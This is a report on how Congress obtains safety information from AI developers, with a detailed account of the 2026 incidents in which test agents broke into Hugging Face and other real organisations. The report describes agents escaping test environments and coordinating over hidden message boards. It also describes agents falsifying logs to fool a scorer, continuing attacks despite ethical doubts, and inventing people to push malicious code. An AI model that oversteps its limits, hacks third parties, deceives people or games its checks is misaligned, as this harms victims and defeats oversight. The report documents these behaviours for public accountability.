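# Disclosure to Congress and the oversight of autonomous, cyber-capable AI

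## How Congress gets information from AI developers

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence test their models for dangerous abilities, record what the models do, and keep most of the results to themselves. The United States Congress would have to write any national law on these models, but it depends largely on the developer for facts about a particular model. Its requests to developers range from informal calls by staff to subpoenas backed by the threat of prison.

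How well these tools work became a pressing question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. On August 10, nineteen House Democrats wrote to the Speaker of the House about the incidents (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that an OpenAI model had reportedly roamed the internet for days before anyone noticed, and that Anthropic had failed for months to detect three intrusions by its own models. Such systems are autonomous and cyber-capable, meaning they can find and exploit weaknesses in software with little or no human help. Congress's ability to oversee them depends a good deal on what it can learn about them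 and how soon.

### What developers know and what they publish

Safety information is what a developer knows about its models' risks, and the most familiar part is test results. For instance, before releasing a model, a developer may ask it to break into a practice network and score how far it gets. Leading developers usually summarise such results in a system card, a document published alongside a new model that also describes its safeguards. The developer decides what the card includes, and readers usually get scores and selected examples. The card describes the model at about the time of release, so it does not cover later events.

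Logs record a model's inputs, outputs and actions during a run. For an agent, they can include every command it ran and the machine's response. Outsiders can use them to check a company's account of an incident. Developers rarely publish full logs because they can contain customers' data, details of security weaknesses, or test questions that lose their value once public.

Two further kinds of record stay mostly inside the company. Incident records show who noticed a problem, when, and what they did next. The company may later publish its own account, but it chooses the timing and wording. Records of internal use show which models staff use before release, for what tasks, and with what access to company systems. These records matter because a model can do harm from inside a company before any customer uses it. Casar and colleagues wanted to know what "failures or potential negligence" had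 led to the intrusions. Logs and incident records help answer that question far more directly than a system card does.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, last updated in March 2026, is the standard guide to procedure. Most of it concerns oversight of federal agencies, but Congress can also use the same tools on private firms.

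| Tool | Who can use it | Must the developer comply? | Time to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff briefing | Any member or committee, through staff | No | No means of enforcement |
| Request letter | Any member of either party | No | No means of enforcement; the sender sets the deadline |
| Hearing | A committee, normally at its chair's call | Only if a subpoena backs the invitation | As for a subpoena |
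| Subpoena | In most House committees the chair alone; in most Senate committees the chair with the senior minority member's consent, or a committee vote | Yes, unless a valid legal objection applies | None if the recipient complies; otherwise the time contempt or a lawsuit takes |
| Contempt or a civil suit | Normally the full House or Senate, then a prosecutor or a court | Yes, on pain of punishment | From some months to several years in past cases |

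Congress gets most of its information through voluntary tools, which the Congressional Research Service calls the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. They are quick, and a company that hopes to influence legislation has a reason to be helpful. But as the Supreme Court observed in 1927, "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". When House Democrats sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, they could set a deadline but could not penalize the companies for missing it.

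A company may decline to brief a congressional committee, but federal law makes a wilfully false statement in a committee's investigation a crime, with up to five years in prison, even when the speaker is not under oath. The Congressional Research Service reads the statute as covering interviews with committee staff. Another statute makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a congressional inquiry, for example by concealing or destroying documents. Both statutes refer to inquiries under the authority of Congress or its bodies, so they are probably harder to apply to a company's response to a letter that members send on their own. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute under either statute.

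At a hearing, a named person testifies before a committee, often under oath and usually in public. A House committee can take testimony with two members present, and a Senate committee with one. Witnesses have no right to cross-examine others, and House rules let their lawyers advise them only on their constitutional rights. A deposition may work better for technical matters. Committee lawyers question the witness in private and under oath, members need not attend, and the lawyers can screen the testimony before any public session. In the Congress that ends in January 2027, all standing House committees except Rules can take depositions, as can several Senate committees.

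A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony, issued under a committee's authority. A developer that thinks a subpoena is unlawful generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause shields legislative work from lawsuits. The developer has to refuse, wait for Congress to act, and raise its objections then. But if someone else holds the records, their owner may sue the holder to stop the handover. If a committee subpoenaed a cloud company for a developer's logs, the developer could therefore go to court before the logs were handed over. Committees also sometimes issue a "friendly subpoena" to give a willing recipient legal cover for handing over material it has a duty to keep confidential.

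### What happens after a refusal

Congress has three ways to enforce a subpoena, and each has a serious drawback.

Criminal contempt of Congress rests on an 1857 statute. The committee reports a refusal to comply, the full chamber votes on it by settled practice, and the presiding officer sends the case to a federal prosecutor. Conviction can bring a fine and up to a year in prison, but Congress may still not get the documents, because the law punishes the refusal without ordering compliance. The executive branch also maintains that it may choose whether to prosecute. It has been least willing to prosecute its own officials when the sitting President directs or endorses their refusal, a protection that a private company could not ordinarily claim. The threat of contempt can still work. During a 1990s investigation of the White House Travel Office, Congress received disputed documents on the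 day the House was due to vote on contempt.

In a civil suit, the chamber asks a federal court to declare that the recipient of a subpoena must comply. If the court agrees and the recipient still refuses, the recipient is in contempt of court. A civil suit aims to obtain the information itself, and it has worked against private parties. In 2016 the Senate authorised a suit against Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising website Backpage, and a district court ruled for the Senate the same year. A statute gives the federal district court in Washington jurisdiction over such suits by the Senate, but the House has no equivalent statute and its position is less certain. When the House sued to obtain testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, a panel of appeal judges twice ruled against it, on different grounds. The full appeals court reversed the first ruling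 and agreed to review the second. The appeal, filed in 2019, ended in May 2021 with a settlement under which McGahn gave a closed-door interview. An earlier House suit, over Justice Department documents about a botched gun-trafficking investigation, took even longer. The House authorised it in 2012, and a district court did not find until 2016 that the committee's need for the documents outweighed the department's interest in secrecy. Both disputes were between two branches of government, so they may overstate the delay that a company could cause. But AI developers release new models several times a year, so even a suit as quick as the Ferrer case could give a committee information about a model that its developer had already replaced.

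The oldest method is inherent contempt, under which the House or Senate sends its own officer to arrest a witness and holds the witness until he or she complies or that Congress ends. Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s.

All of these methods depend on political will as well as legal authority. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, for unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon. Stanton refused on First Amendment grounds. The full committee voted 25 to 13 for contempt, but several members warned of a chilling effect on the press, and the House then sent the matter back to committee, so CBS kept its footage without having to win in court.

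### The constitutional basis and its limits

The Constitution does not expressly give Congress the power to investigate, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that the power is implied. A Senate committee investigating why the Attorney General had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal had demanded testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court held that the Senate was really putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, calling the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function" and reasoning that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information about the conditions it means to change.

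Congress's power to investigate exists to help it legislate, so a compulsory demand must serve a valid legislative purpose, meaning it must concern a subject on which Congress could pass a law. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880), a case about a failed private real estate pool, the Court denied that Congress had any general power to look into citizens' private affairs. Later decisions discredited much of that opinion but did not entirely remove the limit. *Watkins v. United States* (1957) is a better guide to what remains of it. The Court described the investigative power as broad, but held that Congress has no general authority to expose private affairs and may not "expose for the sake of exposure". It also overturned Watkins's contempt conviction on due process grounds. If a witness objects that a question is irrelevant, the committee must explain what it is investigating and how the question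 bears on it.

In practice, Congress can easily meet this test. Judges do not examine members' motives, and a committee need not announce a bill in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Court accepted that a valid investigation may reach dead ends and have no predictable result. *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) introduced stricter review for subpoenas seeking a President's personal papers, but the Congressional Research Service finds no sign that the Court meant to change the rules for other investigations.

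An inquiry into AI agents that break into other companies' systems should pass this test easily. Congress could regulate how developers test such agents or require them to report intrusions, and facts about past failures would inform either law. The way a committee framed its demand could make a case harder. In *Mazars*, the Supreme Court repeated an older rule that Congress may not use a subpoena to try someone for a crime or other wrongdoing, which is work for prosecutors and courts. Casar and colleagues asked about possible negligence, but they also asked what regulation would prevent a repetition, and the second question ties the inquiry most plainly to legislation.

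A developer would have some narrower objections. A committee must stay within the jurisdiction its chamber has given it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of a contempt conviction because a committee with authority over lobbying had pursued a seller of political books. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonably broad demands, although in 1960 the Court upheld a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation on a specified subject. An executive could invoke the right against self-incrimination when testifying, but the company could not, because the right belongs only to individuals.

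It is less clear whether Congress can compel a developer to disclose legal advice. The question matters in practice because companies often have lawyers lead their incident reviews. Congress has long held that it may decide whether to honor attorney-client privilege, which rests on judge-made law. In *Mazars*, however, the Supreme Court remarked in passing that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep such privileges. The remark does not bind other courts, but a developer's lawyers would surely quote it.

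### Who holds these powers, and what changes in January 2027

Casar and colleagues addressed their letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, because as Democrats they could not call a hearing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, pointed out that members of the minority party also cannot compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Each chamber delegates its power to investigate to committees, which act through their chair or by majority vote, and the majority party controls both. Other members can investigate only through requests that recipients may decline.

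The minority party has some leverage. Once a House committee holds a hearing, its minority members can insist on calling their own witnesses. In the Senate, individual members can delay other business until they get an answer. A statute also lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, request information from a federal agency. They might obtain an agency's file on an AI model this way, but the statute does not cover requests to the developer. Since 2023 the House has required the Oversight chair to be one of the seven, so the House minority can make little use of the statute. No court has settled whether members can enforce such a request.

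After the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will take control of both chambers, and of the subpoena power, from Republicans when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). A week after the vote, the law firm K&L Gates counted at least 250 Democratic seats out of 435 in the House (*Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026).

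Every committee chair passes to the new majority, though not all the names are settled. Robert Garcia of California is in line to lead House Oversight, and the committee's Democrats already call him its "Incoming Oversight Chairman" (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). The post is unusually powerful because, under the current rules, the chair can turn a voluntary request into a subpoena after consulting the senior Republican. The law firm K&L Gates considers that consultation little real constraint. In *Democrats Flip the Senate*, another law firm, Jenner & Block, expected Jamie Raskin to chair House Judiciary and reported that Sheldon Whitehouse planned to seek the Senate Judiciary chair. House Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation, also changes hands, as Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*.

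Senate chairs usually have less freedom to issue subpoenas than House chairs. The Judiciary and Commerce committees, two of those most likely to take up AI, generally require either the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote before the chair can issue one. At Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the chair only has to give notice. Jenner & Block adds that each committee can rewrite these rules in January.

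With the majority, Democrats can cite a company for contempt, but President Trump's Justice Department will decide whether to prosecute, so a civil suit may be the more credible threat. AI safety will also compete with other issues for the committees' time. K&L Gates expects Garcia to concentrate on corruption and the cost of living, and the latest investigation in Hendrix and Jackson's list on November 24 concerned the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Each standing House committee must submit an oversight plan early in the new Congress, which should give the first formal indication of whether the 2026 intrusions are on the agenda.

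## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and how long they went unreported

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was one of its own and had escaped during a security test, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, and on August 4 a British government institute reported that agents it was testing had tried to deceive and hack real people.

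Everyone in the argument over disclosure relies on these cases. How slowly the companies seem to have reported them depends a good deal on which event one counts from.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it meant to keep off the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards.

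The first warning signs came from earlier training runs. On May 26, OpenAI's agents got around its block on internet access for the first time, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. That day, other agents used Hugging Face users' login tokens, which had been left exposed online, to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. This happened 51 days before Hugging Face announced a break-in, though OpenAI has found no evidence that it led to the July attack.

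On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were passing messages through a shared internal service, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. After a second alert on July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, and told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. On September 2 Casar, this time writing alone, sent OpenAI a second letter complaining that the company had let evaluations continue after each warning. The complaint is accurate about June but omits the brief pause in July.

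The agents were back on the internet by July 8, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. In under 13 hours they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private test data, and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also used the account of another company's customer to store files, and took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

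OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 after reading the company's notice, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI learned what had happened after a July 19 alert about its own research systems, which the agents had also broken into. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Investigators were able to make this match because Hugging Face had already noticed and investigated the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

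### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the intrusion a "warning shot". It attributed the intrusion partly to the models, which had learned to look for ways to cheat on hard tasks and rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. When the agents got stuck on them, they searched other companies' systems for answers and for clues to how the test was scored.

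The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May did not pass this on to the right people, and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it used on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

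By OpenAI's account, someone in the company knew about unauthorised internet access roughly eight weeks before the public learned of the intrusion. The company conceded that it should have responded sooner to early signals and said it was still reviewing why it had not. This leaves open the question of negligence that Casar and colleagues had raised.

### The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

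OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

The investigators had far more material than the public has seen. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and about 285 transcripts, and it extended both after METR pointed out gaps.

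METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had contacted one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Among agents that had been active on the shared message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model.

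Published accounts disagree about the period that the investigators could examine. Casar gave it as June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave July 7 to July 13, as did Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A footnote in METR's report explains both start dates. OpenAI formally set the period at June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.

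On either account, the period began at least a month after agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fell within the formal dates, but OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude OpenAI's investigation and safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR could check what the agents did during the attack, but OpenAI is the only source for why it took so long to recognise it.

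METR disclosed other limits. Its investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught the agents making mistakes, expected that it had missed others, and could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting choices, though it stood by its findings.

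Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small trials. Casar described this as an attempt "to avoid detection". In the cases METR saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the test's automated scorer and did not mention hiding from people. Falsified entries make logs less reliable whatever the motive, but these cases are weaker evidence that the agents were trying to escape human oversight than Casar's description suggests.

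### The Anthropic test incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It notified two of the organisations on July 27 but could not reach the third. It disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents.

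All three intrusions happened in tests built by an outside contractor, Irregular. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models did not have to break out of anything to get online.

In the case that Anthropic first considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research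 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm, but here only Anthropic and its contractor were in a position to do so, and neither looked until another company's disclosure prompted them to.

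At first Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. It wrote that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task). It argued that the models had been given false information about where they were and had acted reasonably on it. The distinction matters for oversight because better engineering at one contractor can fix a badly configured network, but if the models tend to continue regardless of harm, the same thing could happen elsewhere.

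Casar and colleagues challenged this explanation in their August 10 letter to Anthropic. They pointed out that it seemed to rest on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and that Anthropic's own research had found such statements unreliable. They asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way.

Anthropic later withdrew much of its first account. In a new assessment, it reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The research model's original decision to stop looked like luck, because it kept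 attacking in most of the reruns. The new account of the Opus 4.7 case was also worse than the first, as it reported that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic still maintained that the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been closed off as intended. It found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own. It also reported that newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise, though they still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

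The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first review had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial term of eight weeks. It may examine transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, which gives it much broader access than it had at OpenAI.

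### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the British government. In late July it set seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in ten of those runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the count overstates how widespread the behaviour was.

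In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agents did not escape in this case either. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as evaluators commonly did. It admitted that it had made that choice for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough.

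The unauthorised actions began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut down the runs within an hour. According to Casar and colleagues, the institute made the matter public on August 4. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed a separate case, which Irregular had found, in which OpenAI models reached the internet during a contractor's test after being told that they could not.

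### Working out the delays

The table separates the time it took to recognise each incident from the time it then took to tell the public. Anthropic has given only the month for its earliest cases, so those delays are ranges or minimums.

| Event | First known act | Recognised | Made public | Total delay | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first unauthorised internet access | May 26 | A team noticed at about the time; leaders did not see its importance | July 21, with the Hugging Face disclosure | 56 days | Up to 56 days |
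| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | 10 days | 1 day |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July 24 | July 30 | 91 to 120 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August or later | August 31 or later | At least 212 days | Unknown |
| AISI's test | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 | 10 days | 7 days |

In the cases with known dates, a company or institute that understood it had a serious incident told the public within a week. Most of the longer delays came from failing to notice the incident. A reporting deadline that runs only from when a developer recognises an incident would not have shortened those months of delay.

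The length of the delay depends on when OpenAI knew, which is hard to decide. The public announcement came 24 days after the alert of June 27 and 16 days after the alert of July 5. OpenAI can fairly say that its agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face on either date, so there was no such intrusion to report. But by July 5 its staff knew that a test had led to the takeover of an internal system, and one of its teams had known since late May that agents were getting online. Whether OpenAI should have reported those facts to anyone outside the company is a matter of judgement, and at the time only OpenAI was in a position to make it.

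The 56-day figure also understates OpenAI's delay in one respect. The July 21 announcement dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. The date of the first crossing appeared in the technical report of August 26, 92 days after the crossing.

### What came out later

OpenAI's first announcement named one victim. By the end of July, the company had disclosed that its agents had accessed four more outside services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). In early August, OpenAI told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The number of agents involved became public with the reports of August 26.

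Some of this shows only that investigations take time. OpenAI was still reconstructing events when it first spoke publicly, and Anthropic said its first search was incomplete and its first explanation wrong partly because it wanted to publish quickly. Waiting for certainty would have left the public uninformed for longer. But an early disclosure cannot be treated as a full account, so someone has to keep asking questions after it is published.

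Other disclosures are harder to excuse in this way. On September 7, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed another episode, in which its agents took over a German wiki forum much as they had used the message board in the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reported that the company revealed later that month that agents had accessed data from US government websites.

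Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported on September 26 that in another escape, agents had got out of a test environment that OpenAI had strengthened after the July attack, and that the company had paused training for the second time. The escape had happened only the weekend before, so OpenAI noticed and reported at least this escape much faster than earlier ones.

OpenAI's record since then is mixed. In mid-October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them "critical". According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not discover or disclose those two until months after they occurred.

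## The case for continuing disclosure to Congress

Congress learned of most of these incidents when the companies announced them publicly. Some members want a standing arrangement for disclosure instead. In an August 10 letter to Anthropic, Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and 20 other House Democrats asked whether the company would commit to "continuous disclosure and engagement with Congress to ensure needed transparency" (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

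The members did not define the phrase. It appears in one part of the seventh of 17 questions, with no schedule or list of records attached. The companion letter to OpenAI, which 29 members signed, does not include it. The other questions better indicate what the members would want to keep receiving. They asked each company how often in the past year a model in internal use had gone outside its permitted limits, for example by obtaining credentials that nobody had issued to it, and how many of those events the company had reported to any government body, affected party or the public. They also asked how many previously unknown software flaws the models had found, and whether the companies had told the software's maintainers and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The answers would change with each new model, so a single reply would soon be out of date.

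Not all the others who want more disclosure want it to go to Congress. On July 31 the consumer group Public Citizen published *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter whose signers included more than 40 organisations and ten individuals, mostly academics. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* described the groups as public interest and left-leaning, and many of them work mainly on climate or consumer issues. They urged Congress to open an investigation immediately and to consider binding safeguards and independent oversight, but they did not ask for continuing disclosure. A day earlier, Branch (2026), Public Citizen's director of federal AI policy, came closer to asking for it in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, which urged Congress to obtain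 "all relevant incident reports and technical findings". Members of both parties have also proposed mandatory outside audits, in which auditors would see a developer's records before any member of Congress did.

### Writing law without the facts

One argument for continuing disclosure is that only Congress can write national law on AI, and to write it well, members need to know what has gone wrong and why. Developers hold most of that knowledge, so Congress needs access to it. Casar and colleagues reasoned this way when they asked the Speaker for hearings where chief executives would testify under oath and independent experts would also appear.

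The Anthropic test incidents show how much a legislator's response can depend on the facts. A legislator who relied on Anthropic's first account, which mainly blamed the test set-up, might have written only security standards for contractors. Those standards would still help, but they would not deal with the recklessness that Anthropic later found in its models. A reckless model can also do harm when it has internet access for a legitimate reason, as the agents in the British institute's test did.

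Developers do not always have the facts either. Branch argued that the Hugging Face intrusion had disproved Congress's long-held assumption that developers understood what their systems could do and controlled the environments in which they ran. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July 5 alert did not know that agents had been passing messages to one another, so a law requiring them to tell Congress everything they knew that day would not have brought this to light. A disclosure law would also need to require developers to monitor their systems. The members seem to have seen this problem, because in the last question of each letter they asked what the company still did not know.

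An agency might gather the facts better than Congress could. In September, Common Dreams reported on a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. They modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted it to have subpoena power and legal protection for confidential material. Congress can legislate on aviation from the board's findings without listening to cockpit recordings itself, and it could presumably legislate on AI from the new agency's findings in the same way.

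This is a good reply, but the agency does not exist, and only Congress can create it. Members would have to decide which incidents the agency should investigate, what records developers must keep for it, and how soon developers must notify it. Members need some facts from developers to make those choices, but a reliable summary would usually do instead of raw logs. For instance, the dates on which staff noticed each intrusion are enough to show that a reporting deadline that starts only at that point would miss most of the delay.

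### Companies that judge their own conduct

The second argument is that a developer's summary of its own failures may not be trustworthy. Only the developer holds the evidence, and it decides which failures matter, what caused them and what to publish. It also has commercial reasons to prefer a mild account. Someone without those reasons should therefore see the evidence.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, made this case in August in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They wrote that the public knew of the intrusions "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". This was true of the Anthropic test incidents but less true of the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face announced five days before OpenAI did. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the public would have known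 about the attack and that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent, but perhaps not whose agent it was.

A better example of self-judgement is in the August 10 letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets which safeguards a model needs at each level of risk. By the members' account, the company acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy, nearly a year after promising to develop them. That same month, it released a model that it rated high risk for cybersecurity. It left out safeguards that the framework prescribed against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If this is right, OpenAI exempted itself from its own rule based on its judgement of an ability it could not measure well.

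Voluntary cooperation between companies does little about this. Public Citizen and its co-signers objected that alliances like the Open Secure AI Alliance, a new industry initiative, cannot compel anyone to join or hold members to account after a failure. Branch accepted that they are useful for sharing technical expertise, but said nobody should mistake them for public accountability.

None of this shows that the independent reader should be Congress. Freedman and Hadfield started from the same premises but support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill under which licensed outside experts would judge whether a developer's safety policies keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They compared these experts to the auditors of a public company's accounts. Such experts could examine a test environment or rerun an experiment, which members of Congress and most of their staff could not.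 Members also have political reasons to prefer a harsh or sometimes a lenient account, so they are not obviously more neutral than the company.

Congress still has a role in deciding who audits AI developers and on what terms. In his September 2 letter to OpenAI, Casar dismissed the METR and Redwood Research review as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". That was a little unfair to the investigators, who pressed for more access and published the limits of their work. But OpenAI chose them, and its safeguards were outside the agreed scope. An auditor has some reason to be tactful if the developer picks it and can decline to invite it back. A law could fix the scope in advance and require the auditor to report to Congress or an agency as well as to the developer. Congress would then rely on the auditor's findings and could ask what the auditor had been unable to examine.

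#### Whether raw logs would settle the matter

This is also the strongest argument for demanding raw logs. Both August 10 letters asked the companies to publish them. Anthropic replied that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour in all three incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called this an assertion that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs.

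Logs would help an outsider check a company's account of what its model did. They would show what the model was told about the test environment, which commands it ran, and whether it came across signs that its target was real. It is harder to learn from them whether different safeguards would have stopped the attack, because the logs record runs in which those safeguards were off. Someone would have to run the same tasks again with the safeguards on to find out.

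The written reasoning in the logs can also mislead, as the members had pointed out to Anthropic. They asked whether the company had used other methods, such as measuring the model's internal activity or rerunning the task with changes. Anthropic later withdrew much of its first explanation, partly because of reruns. A committee that had only the original transcripts might well have accepted that explanation, because they show the model concluding that it was in a simulation.

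The full logs would contain far more text than Congress could read and would still leave some of the main questions unanswered. An independent team with both the logs and the model could answer more of them and write a summary that others could rely on. Congress would then want to make sure that the developer preserves the logs, so that a committee can have particular claims checked later. The members allowed for something like this on one point when they asked for the models' reasoning or, failing that, a detailed description of it.

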